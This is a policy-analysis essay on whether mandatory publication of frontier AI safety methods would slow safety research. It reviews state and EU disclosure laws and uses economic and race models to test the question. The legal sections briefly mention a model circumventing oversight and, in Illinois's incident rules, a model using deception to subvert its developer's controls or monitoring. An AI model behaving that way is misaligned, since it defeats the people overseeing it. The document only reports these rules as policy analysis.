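# Whether mandatory publication of frontier safety methods slows safety progress elsewhere

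## What the law makes frontier developers publish about safety

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 2025 and 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union adopted rules that make these companies tell the public how they manage catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, or that it escapes its developer's control and does damage on a very large scale. Each rule creates a publication duty, which is a legal obligation to make specified information public rather than give it only to a regulator.

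Some people want the law to make developers publish their safety research too, so that everyone can use a technique one company invents for making models safer. One objection is that this could slow safety progress outside the company that publishes. Companies may invest less in research they have to give away, and others may copy the results instead of doing their own research. How far this objection applies to existing laws depends on what they require developers to publish.

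### Four kinds of safety information

A developer that builds a filter to stop its model from helping design pathogens could disclose four different things about the filter.

A safety framework is a document that describes how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. For example, it might commit the company to having a filter in place before releasing any model above a certain level of biological skill. Test results would show how well the filter held up when testers tried to get around it. An incident report would describe a case where someone got around it and caused harm. A safety method is the technique, described well enough for another team to use. For the filter, that would include how the company produced its training examples, what it trained on them, where it set the threshold for refusing a request, and perhaps which earlier attempts failed.

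The worry about lost incentives mostly concerns methods. A rival that learns from a published framework that a developer uses a filter still has to work out how to build one. But a technique for testing whether a model is dangerous is also a safety method, so a test report that explains how the testers worked reveals some of their method as well as the result. The important questions about a statute are therefore how much explanation it requires and who receives it.

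| | Safety framework | Test results | Incident reports | Reproducible methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public, with redactions | Public summaries at release; summaries on internal use go to the state | To the state, within 15 days | No publication duty |
| New York, RAISE Act | Public, with redactions | Public disclosures at release; summaries on internal use go to the state | To the state, within 72 hours | No publication duty reported |
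| Illinois, SB 315 | Public from 2028, with redactions | Public summaries at release; summaries on internal use go to the state | To the state, within 72 hours | No publication duty |
| EU Code of Practice | Public summary, where necessary | Public high-level description, where necessary; full results go to the AI Office | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days | Detailed descriptions go to the AI Office only |

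### The three state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came first. The governor approved it on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's record of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide from the AI evaluation organization METR, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, at least one model using 10^26 or more floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). "Large" frontier developers, which also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties.

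California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The section lists ten subjects for the framework, including the thresholds at which the developer judges that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies after assessing a model against those thresholds, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Another subject is the risk from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

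The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten subjects. A company could write that it trains filters to catch requests about weapons and tests them before release, and the section sets no level of technical detail that would rule this out. An engineer who wanted to build the same filters would still have to find out nearly everything.

The second public document is the transparency report, due when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. All frontier developers must include basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. This requirement is the closest the statute comes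 to covering methods, since risk assessment partly involves technique. But developers only have to provide summaries, and nothing in the section requires enough detail for an outsider to repeat a test or rebuild a safeguard. The section encourages developers to disclose more but expressly states that they don't have to.

Subdivision (f) narrows the duty further by letting a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects for as long as its owner keeps it secret, and an unpublished safety technique could well be one if it gives its owner an advantage over competitors. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and its justification, as far as the grounds for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted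 text for five years. A developer can therefore lawfully remove a method that its framework or report would otherwise have contained, but it must disclose that it removed something.

Large developers send other information to California's Office of Emergency Services, including summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. Frontier developers also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them, as Kodama and Chen explain. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Kodama and Chen also point out that the commitments in a framework legally bind the company, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the public text general, because the company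 might break any specific promise it makes there.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The statement of intent in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* refers to creating more transparency and to collective safety that depends in part on developers taking due care. These aims concern holding companies to account, and a legislature can pursue them without making any technique available to other laboratories.

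New York's duties resemble California's. According to a National Law Review compliance guide, frontier developers must generally publish a basic transparency report, and large ones must also publish a framework and make fuller disclosures at release. The thresholds for computing power and revenue are the same as California's. The framework's subjects include risk assessment, mitigation, third-party evaluation and the security of model weights, and the law also permits redactions. Summaries of assessments for internal use go to the New York State Department of Financial Services, which houses the office that implements the Act. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, far sooner than in California. None of the duties listed in the guide requires reproducible methods.

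Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* emphasizes how similar the two laws have become. The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Kodama and Chen agree that the laws are similar but say that New York requires more detailed frameworks. If they are right, New York's law may reveal more about how developers organize their risk management, though not in enough detail for others to copy it.

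The public will see only part of what the state learns from incidents. The New York office must report to the governor and leading legislators, but according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the law bars it from including anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It is the first state law to mandate independent third-party safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the requirement to file disclosure statements with the state and the whistleblower protections take effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit requirements on January 1, 2028.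 The firm considers the three states together to have created a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all of them.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's ten framework subjects and grounds for redaction almost word for word. It also requires the summaries of risk assessments in a transparency report to be machine-readable, to make developers' claims about their models easier to verify, but it doesn't require the summaries to go into more depth.

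The audit is the larger addition. Every year a large developer must hire a third party to check its compliance, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published, and could come to know the company's safety methods quite well. To keep that knowledge from spreading, the Act lets the developer require the auditor to work on its premises, forbid copying, restrict note-taking and impose confidentiality. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The report must explain the audit's methodology rather than the developer's safety methods.

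Illinois also exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use, unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from its Freedom of Information Act. Developers must report, for example, when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Many safety researchers elsewhere would want to study such a case, but the report goes to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short plain statement of what happened. From 2029, the agency will produce a yearly report for the governor and the legislature with anonymized and aggregated information about incidents.

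### The European Code of Practice

The European Union collects far more information about developers' methods than the three states do, but requires them to publish somewhat less. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, and the chairs who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 of them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. A company that declines, as Meta did, must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

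Under the Code, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory's two main documents are a framework and, for each model it places on the market, a Model Report. The signatory must send the Model Report to the European AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, without redactions unless national security law requires them. For each relevant test of a model, the signatory must describe the tasks, the scoring and how testers drew out the model's full abilities, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. It must also describe every safety mitigation it has implemented and its limitations. The AI Office can request a detailed description of the tests and mitigations, and signatories must keep that documentation for at least ten years after the model reaches the market.

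The Code requires tests of high scientific rigor to be reproducible. Its glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, so that other researchers can validate or improve on them. A signatory can demonstrate this by securely releasing adequate amounts of its test data, code and documentation to the AI Office, or by having an independent third party successfully reproduce the results. It can therefore meet the standard without publishing the materials.

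Measure 10.2 governs what the public receives. Signatories publish summarized versions of the framework and the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their mitigations less effective. The summarized Model Report includes high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the mitigations. A signatory need not publish even this summary if the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model under the Code's criteria. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that the Code's separate transparency chapter, which covers general model documentation, recommends public release but does not require it.

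Incident reporting follows the same pattern, but the reports must be more detailed than in Illinois. Developers must give the AI Office the chain of events and a root-cause analysis that covers the inputs involved and any failure or circumvention of the mitigations. The deadline for the first report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights.

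The Code calls for signatories in many cases to adopt at least the state of the art in risk management, which requires them to know what it is. But the fullest descriptions of it are in the AI Office's files, under confidentiality rules. The Code's recitals mention the advantages of sharing test methods and infrastructure, and refer to future agreements between companies that protect sensitive information. Companies could share methods this way without making them public, but only if they cooperate.

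### What legislators and companies propose

Most pending proposals would extend similar requirements to more places. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds signs of an emerging consensus on making developers implement and publish safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws.

At the federal level, Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary from November, describes an early, private draft that is one of several competing proposals. Covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans (the frameworks discussed above), release public reports on new models with some account of test results, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce.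 Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If Congress passed it in this form, it would largely determine what American developers must publish and in how much detail.

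On November 18, 2026, California released recommendations for further AI safety legislation. They propose safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to the legal news service Law360 (Varona, 2026). The standards might eventually prescribe particular methods, but a state can require a company to use a method without requiring its inventor to publish the details.

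A duty to publish safety research itself would have to be worded differently from any of these texts. It would have to require disclosure of techniques, where present law requires approaches and summaries, and set a standard of detail, which could be modelled on the Code's definition of reproducibility. The exceptions would be the hardest part to draft. Developers allowed to redact trade secrets could withhold many of the methods the duty was meant to bring out, but forbidding those redactions would take something of commercial value from them, as in the objection. Legislators would probably want to keep the exception for public safety in either case, because a full account of how a safeguard works can also help someone defeat it.

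## What it would mean for publication to slow safety progress elsewhere

If a legislature required safety methods to be published, the claim that this slowed safety progress elsewhere could be true for some groups of readers and not others. It could also be true if progress is measured by how much research those readers do, but false if it is measured by how much they know.

### Elsewhere, progress and slow

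"Elsewhere" could mean rival frontier developers, who compete with the publisher for customers and have the staff to use almost anything it publishes. It could mean outside researchers, such as those at universities, most of whom don't compete with the publisher. Or it could mean developers abroad whose models are some way behind the frontier. A California law might not bind them, so they could read what others publish without publishing anything themselves.

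"Progress" could mean research effort, the money and time people spend on safety research. It could also mean the knowledge available to a group, which includes its own findings and whatever it can use of other people's. These can move in opposite directions. For example, two labs might each finish ten safety projects a year, all on different problems, and each publish two of them. Each lab then knows the results of twelve projects, and the public knows four. If a new law makes the labs publish everything and each cuts back to seven projects, research effort falls by 30%, but each lab and the public now know fourteen results. If each lab cuts back to five projects instead, everyone knows ten results, which is two fewer than each lab knew before but six more than the public did.

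A third meaning of progress is that the models companies deploy become safer. A developer might know about a safeguard and leave it out because it makes the product slower. It might also adopt a published safeguard and then feel able to release a more dangerous model sooner.

Mandatory publication slows safety progress elsewhere if that progress is slower than it would have been without the law. Developers already publish some methods voluntarily. In a 2017 paper, for example, researchers described reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) notes that firms have extensively refined the method and that it remains central to frontier systems. A duty to publish would have done little to spread that paper further. Such a duty can only speed up the spread of methods that a developer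 would have kept secret, or would have published later or in less detail. The possible losses include research that a company would have done and published voluntarily, but does not do because of the duty.

The gains would probably arrive before the losses. Developers could publish methods they have already worked out within months of the law taking effect, whereas a cut in research budgets would reduce discoveries only some years later. An early evaluation could therefore make the duty look better than it was.

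### The argument in four premises

The objection to mandatory publication is an argument with four premises:

1. The duty brings out usable methods that would otherwise have stayed private for longer.
2. Readers of those methods then do less safety research of their own, or less varied research.
3. Companies that have to publish invest less in safety research.
4. These losses are larger than the gain from methods spreading faster.

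If mandatory publication reveals nothing that another team can use, readers have no reason to stop their own work and publishers lose little by complying. If it reveals usable methods, readers or publishers might cut back their research, and either cutback alone would be a loss. But usable methods also produce the benefit, so a more effective requirement doesn't automatically strengthen the objection that publication slows safety progress. That objection fails if the faster spread of methods is worth more than the research that people stop doing.

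Economists have long made similar claims about research in general. *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (Leahy and Neary, 2007) traces them to work by Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962. A firm pays the full cost of its research, but some of the benefit, called a spillover, goes to others who didn't pay. The share of the value that the firm can keep is called appropriability. When appropriability is low, firms invest less than would be best for everyone. They also have a reason to free-ride by using others' research instead of doing their own.

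Trout applies this reasoning to AI safety. Small improvements to established techniques often pay for themselves, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is a better product. But research into rare catastrophes gives companies a much less reliable advantage, and exploratory work has large upfront costs and findings that spread easily. Trout therefore strongly suspects that companies do too little of it. Trout infers this from the character of the research and doesn't measure how much any company loses through spillovers. Trout also works for a company that insures AI risks, and the article recommends mandatory insurance. Still, if the inference is right, a publication duty would have the least commercial incentive left to weaken in exploratory research on catastrophic risk, and losing any of that research would do the most harm.

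Two formal models cover safety incentives for AI developers and the businesses that build on their technology. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows that a developer may invest too little in safety because it isn't fully compensated for the benefit its investment creates. The model excludes catastrophic risks. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak safety requirement on the downstream business alone can make the final product less safe. The developer can cut its own spending because it knows the other firm must reach the minimum. Readers of published methods might similarly cut their own safety spending, although rivals don't share revenue as the firms in these models do.

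### A model of two labs

A small model shows what we must assume about developers' motives for the four premises to hold. Its numbers are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple rather than to describe real companies.

Two identical labs each decide how much safety research to do. Call the amounts x₁ and x₂, and let each unit cost 1. Each lab has a safety stock, which is all the safety knowledge it can use. For the first lab this is

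S₁ = x₁ + s·x₂

where s is the share of its rival's research that it can use. The second lab's stock is S₂ = x₂ + s·x₁. Outsiders do no research themselves and can use s(x₁ + x₂). Before the duty s is 0.2, because some knowledge gets out anyway through voluntary papers and staff who change jobs. The duty raises it to 0.8, which takes for granted that the law brings out usable methods. Each lab then chooses the amount of research that leaves it best off after costs, given what the other lab does.

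The first case is labs that care only about how safe their own models are. The benefit to the first lab can be modelled as 100·ln S₁, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of knowledge is worth a little less than the one before. One more unit of research brings a benefit of 100/S₁ and costs 1. The lab keeps going until the two are equal, at S₁ = 100, whatever the value of s. Since the labs are identical, x(1 + s) = 100. Each lab does 83 units of research before the duty and 56 after it, and the total falls from 167 to 111.

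In this version, publication slows progress only if progress is measured by research effort. The labs free-ride on each other as the objection predicts, and research falls by a third. But each lab's stock is still 100, because what it borrows exactly replaces the research it no longer does, and the outsiders' stock rises from 33 to 89.

Now suppose that each lab also wants to be ahead of its rival, perhaps because customers prefer the safer model. Add 0.5(S₁ − S₂) to the first lab's benefit. A unit of its research raises its own stock by 1 and its rival's by s, so the lead grows by only 1 − s. The lab stops when

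100/S₁ + 0.5(1 − s) = 1

and each lab's stock is therefore 100/(1 − 0.5(1 − s)). This is 167 before the duty and 111 after it. A unit of research used to buy 0.8 units of lead and now buys 0.2, so a large part of the reason for doing it has gone. Total research drops from 278 to 123. The publishers have invested less, and each lab has ended up with less knowledge even though it can read most of what its rival finds. Outsiders still gain, from 56 to 99.

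Outsiders lose as well only if the labs care much more about the lead. With a weight of 0.95 instead of 0.5, each lab's stock falls from 417 to 123 and the outsiders' stock falls from 139 to 110. Outsiders neither gain nor lose at a weight of about 0.86, where, before the duty, the value of the lead covers about 69% of the cost of each unit of research. This figure depends on the chosen values of s and on the logarithm, but it suggests how strong the commercial motive would have to be before publication harmed people who don't compete with the labs.

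Labs could also have a reason to want their rivals to be safe. If one company's model caused a disaster, governments might restrict all of them, and a large enough disaster would harm everyone directly. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a news article about a model discussed below, makes the point that a catastrophe affects every firm regardless of which one caused it. To represent this, replace the lead term with 50·ln S₂, so that the first lab gains when the second knows more. A unit of the first lab's research now also brings it 50s/S₂ by way of its rival, and it stops when

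100/S₁ + 50s/S₂ = 1

If the labs are identical, each lab's stock of safety knowledge is 100 + 50s. When the law takes effect, this stock rises from 110 to 140, because a published method can prevent accidents at the rival lab as well as at the publisher. It rises even though total research falls from 183 to 156.

| What each lab values | Total research | Each lab's stock | Outsiders' stock |
|---|---|---|---|
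| Its own safety only | 167 → 111 | 100 → 100 | 33 → 89 |
| Its own safety and a lead (weight 0.5) | 278 → 123 | 167 → 111 | 56 → 99 |
| Its own safety and a lead (weight 0.95) | 694 → 137 | 417 → 123 | 139 → 110 |
| Its own safety and its rival's | 183 → 156 | 110 → 140 | 37 → 124 |

Research effort falls in every row of the table, so evidence that companies spend less after a disclosure law would not show that anyone had less safety knowledge. The main disagreement is about motives. Someone who thinks developers do safety research mainly to beat each other should expect publication to slow safety progress a lot, while someone who thinks they mainly fear accidents, including those at other companies, should expect it to help. Developers probably have both motives, and which one dominates depends on how safety knowledge makes money for the company that holds it.

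A law might also bind only one of the labs, for example if the other is abroad. Suppose the foreign lab can use 0.8 of the publishing lab's research, while the publishing lab can still use only 0.2 of the foreign lab's. If both care only about their own safety, the foreign lab cuts its research from 83 units to 24, and the publishing lab increases its own from 83 to 95 because it now has less to borrow.

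If both labs also value a lead at 0.5, each cuts its research by a third, from 139 to 93. The publisher's stock of knowledge falls from 167 to 111, while the foreign lab's stays at 167 and the outsiders' rises from 56 to 93, so nobody elsewhere has less knowledge than before. The publisher does have good reason to complain that such a law has put it behind a foreign rival.

### The same trade-off in the economics of research

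The two-lab model resembles a more complex one that economists have used for decades. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that do research to reduce their production costs. The first firm's cost per unit of output is A − x₁ − β·x₂, where A is its starting cost and β is the share of its rival's research that spills over. The reduction, x₁ + β·x₂, has the same form as the safety stock. The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce, and each additional unit of research costs more than the last.

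When the firms decide separately, each does an amount of research equal to

(a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

where a and b describe consumer demand and γ sets the cost of research. The product (2 − β)(1 + β) happens to be 2.16 both when β is 0.2 and when β is 0.8, so the bottom line of the formula doesn't change between them. The top line falls by a third, and so does each firm's research. The total reduction in each firm's costs stays exactly the same. These are the same proportions as for labs that care only about their own safety, even though the firms here are direct competitors.

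In the formula, the cost reduction is greatest when β is 0.5. Up to that point, more spillovers reduce costs because the firms gain more from sharing than they lose through weaker incentives, but beyond it the losses are larger. If safety research worked like this, a duty to publish some methods, or to publish them after a delay, could do better than either secrecy or complete disclosure.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin also ask what happens if the firms choose their research jointly while still competing for customers. When β is above 0.5 they do more research together than they would separately, because each now counts the benefit to the other. When it is below 0.5 they do less, since they no longer try to outdo each other. The same thing happens in the two-lab model when the labs value a lead at 0.5. If they chose jointly, one lab's lead would be the other's deficit and the two terms would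 cancel out, so the labs would do 200 units of research in total at any level of sharing. Separately they do 278 units before the duty and 123 after it. Joint research would therefore be a poor idea under secrecy and a good one under mandatory publication, when it would also raise each lab's stock from 111 to 180.

A legislature worried that a publication duty would weaken incentives for safety research could combine it with a jointly funded research programme. Trout proposes a similar scheme, in which AI companies would have to join a shared insurer that also funded safety research.

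The effect of a publication duty also depends on how much research already spills over to other labs. In a short 1990 correction to their 1988 article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin say that general research done well before any product is harder for a firm to keep to itself than specific, applied development. If that holds for AI, a duty would make less difference to exploratory safety research, much of which would spread anyway, and more to the engineering details of a particular company's safeguards. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin call their 1988 analysis very partial, and it concerns firms that want to make products more cheaply. It supports the logic of the two-lab model but can't supply the actual numbers for safety.

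### Duplication, learning and new competitors

In the two-lab model, everything the rival finds is new, but two labs working in secret will sometimes both solve the same problem. If they then publish and do less research, some of the lost work would only have repeated what the other lab found. Duplication also makes sharing less valuable, because a lab gains nothing from reading a result it already has. But some repetition is useful, since a second team may find a mistake or a better method. Counting lost projects therefore overstates the harm if the projects were redundant, and understates it if the labs stop trying different approaches to the same problem.

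The model also omits the effort of learning, since it lets a lab use 80% of what its rival publishes without knowing anything about the subject. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argue that firms do research partly to understand other people's research. They call the resulting skill absorptive capacity, the ability to recognize, understand and apply outside knowledge. A company with no interpretability researchers, for example, would get little from a rival's detailed paper on reading a model's internal workings.

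Spillovers can also give firms a reason to do more research. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) explain in *Absorptive Capacity* that the more a firm's competitors reveal, the more it gains from being able to follow them. This incentive works against the usual one to free-ride and can outweigh it when learning is difficult. It is also relatively stronger when rivals' advances do less damage to a firm's profits. Their regressions, on data from 1,719 business units in American manufacturing, confirmed that the effect of appropriability on research spending depends on how easy it is to learn in an industry. Jaravel and Aghion (2015), in *Knowledge spillovers, innovation and growth*, draw out the implication that one firm's research can encourage another's.

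To see how much this could matter, suppose the first lab in the two-lab model can use s·√(x₁·x₂) of its rival's work instead of s·x₂. Under this formula, a version of one that Leahy and Neary discuss, a lab that does no research can use none of its rival's. For identical labs that care only about their own safety, each stock becomes 100(1 + 0.5s). The duty raises it from 110 to 140, whereas in the original model it stayed at 100. Total research still falls, from 183 to 156, but the drop is 15% instead of a third because a lab that cuts its own research can also use less of its rival's.

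Publication also helps outsiders less when methods are hard to learn. Leahy and Neary show in a more general model that effective spillovers are smaller when firms need their own research to absorb a rival's. In the two-lab model, that would mean outsiders with few staff got much less than 80% of what the labs publish. How much they got would also depend on what the duty required labs to publish. Cohen and Levinthal say that if a firm could use outside knowledge without any expertise, its own research would do nothing for its ability to learn. A rule requiring code and step-by-step instructions would come closer to that case than one requiring a research paper. It would spread methods to more people and give them less reason to keep their own researchers.

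Finally, the model has exactly two labs. Published safety methods might make it cheaper for a new company to build an AI model that customers and regulators will accept. That company might contribute its own research or just increase the pressure on everyone to release models quickly. A company that made its money from safety techniques might also close if it had to give them away.

### Models of AI races

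Safety stocks measure what labs know, but the safety of deployed models also depends on how much the labs rush. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model of this. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, several competitors race to develop transformative AI first, and each chooses a level of safety. Cutting safety improves a competitor's chance of winning, which encourages the others to cut theirs. No competitor discovers or shares a safety method in this model, but it suggests a possible benefit of publication, because a method that makes safety easier to achieve could reduce how much speed a company has to give up for it.

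*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks). In the model, when more firms join the race, the industry puts more of its resources into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. New competitors are therefore a drawback of publication if published methods help them to enter.

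In the first version of the two-lab model, each lab spends 28 units less on research and knows just as much as before. If a lab uses the savings to make its models more capable, it may face larger dangers with the same safety knowledge. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner. The effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms, and with few competitors, more resources can make the race safer. Savings from free-riding might have similar effects, although the paper doesn't study shared research.

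*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) connects safety progress to the pace of the race. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop their capabilities, while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The firms race if the danger is low, but the leader prefers to pause and let safety catch up if the danger is high enough.

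Faster safety progress makes this restraint easier to sustain. If publication sped up safety research, it could therefore both improve safety methods and slow the race, and if it slowed research, it could do the opposite. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop their models. The rate of safety progress is also set from outside the model, so nobody in it can free-ride on safety research. Fudenberg and Koh recommend transparency about how capable a firm's unreleased models are, which a firm could reveal without publishing any safety method.

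*AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), models free-riding between two firms that each decide whether to release a technology now or wait. Releasing it shows everyone whether it is safe, so each firm may wait for the other to take the risk. This delays deployment, which is harmful if society needs to learn from real use but might be welcome if an unsafe release would be a disaster. A large advantage for the first firm to release can instead lead both to rush. Rushing is more likely when the two technologies are similar enough that they tend to be safe or unsafe together. Published methods could increase that similarity if they led labs to adopt the same safeguards. This is one way less varied research might make deployed models more dangerous without reducing anyone's knowledge.

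*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressures behind racing into discounting of the future, the danger each firm imposes on the others, and the contest to win. The last two resemble two motives in the two-lab model, fear of a rival's accident and desire for a lead, which had opposite effects on what labs know after publication.

Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft about competition between countries, models a leader that shares some of its discoveries with a country that is behind if that country agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Both can learn as fast as they would have separately while spending less, because they don't duplicate discoveries. The leader has a reason to keep its promise, since the other country could start racing again if the sharing stopped. Stafford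 and Trager compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear energy in return for not seeking weapons.

A publication duty would spread knowledge without requiring anything in return. A developer abroad could read the methods and keep racing, and the leader would have less to offer it in a negotiation. How much that matters depends on whether followers want safety methods badly enough to hold back in exchange for them. Stafford and Trager don't model investment in safety, and the discoveries in their bargain are useful technology of all kinds. A country that cares mostly about catching up would probably give up very little for a better way of testing whether its models are dangerous, so the leader would lose almost no bargaining power with that country by publishing such methods.

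## How safety knowledge differs from a patentable invention

Patent law has required inventors to explain their inventions for centuries, so it is an obvious source of evidence on how compulsory publication affects research. But it gives inventors temporary exclusive rights in return, which a duty to publish safety methods would not. Safety methods also differ from most patented inventions in how they earn money, what happens when a rival uses them, and how well they work once everyone knows about them.

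### The patent bargain

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, usually 20 years from the application. In return, Section 112 of the US patent statute requires the inventor to describe the invention in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that would enable a person skilled in the field to make and use it. According to *Enablement of Chemical/Biotechnical Applications*, a US Patent and Trademark Office document, Congress wanted inventors to go beyond disclosure and teach the public, so that everyone can use the invention once the patent expires.

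Lawyers call this requirement enablement. A patent meets it if a skilled reader could make the invention work without undue or unreasonable experimentation, a test the USPTO traces to a 1916 Supreme Court decision.

A 2023 case about cholesterol-lowering drugs shows how strict the test can be. Amgen claimed a whole class of antibodies in its patents but gave the amino acid sequences of only 26 and described two procedures for finding others. Sanofi, a competitor, argued that Amgen was claiming potentially millions more antibodies than it had taught anyone to make. Both lower courts agreed with Sanofi, and the Supreme Court did too in *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi*. Justia's summary of the case, *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023), describes Amgen's two procedures as little more than research assignments. The summaries that California requires from AI developers would fail the same test by a wide margin.

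Unlike the patent system, a duty to publish safety methods would require developers to explain their methods without giving them exclusive rights, so rivals could use a method on the day it was published. A developer might try to patent the method first, but would have trouble proving that a rival had used a patented training technique inside the rival's own data centre.

Patents are also optional. An inventor who expects to gain more from secrecy can keep the invention as a trade secret, so only inventors who think a patent is worth the disclosure publish through one. A publication duty would also apply to companies that would have chosen to keep their safety methods secret.

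### How the knowledge earns its reward

A patent holder makes money by selling the invention without competition or by charging others for a licence. Both depend on the right to stop others from using the invention. If a drug company lost its patent, cheaper copies would take many of its sales, even though the drug worked as well as before.

Some safety research earns money in nearly the same way. Tsoy gives the example of a travel agency that uses a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay more for a model that makes this mistake less often. In Tsoy's model, the company that supplies the AI profits from safety work through its fees, even if nobody blames it for the errors. Trout makes a similar point about hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as fact.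 Hallucinations discourage businesses from using AI for high-stakes work, so a company that solved the problem would have a substantial advantage over its competitors. It would lose much of that advantage if it had to publish the solution.

Other rewards don't depend on keeping rivals out. Suppose a developer finds a better way to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Whether or not anyone else uses the test, it makes the developer less likely to release a dangerous model and better prepared for regulators. The European Code of Practice in many cases calls for signatories to adopt at least the state of the art, so if the developer publishes the test, rivals might even have to match it at their own expense.

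A company gains a reputation from its safety methods only if customers, officials and potential employees have heard of them. A publication duty would weaken this reward a little, because publishing would no longer show that a company was unusually responsible, but the company would still get credit for good work.

These rewards may be too small to pay for much research. As evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks, Trout cites OpenAI disbanding its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to get "more" or "much more" priority. When the question's examples included common problems such as biased decisions, the share was the same, but fewer chose "much more". The survey measured opinions about what the field should do, not what companies gain from safety work.

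### What happens when a rival uses it

A patent holder loses money when a competitor uses the invention without paying, but a frontier developer might benefit when a competitor uses its safety method, because a disaster caused by the competitor's model could harm them both.

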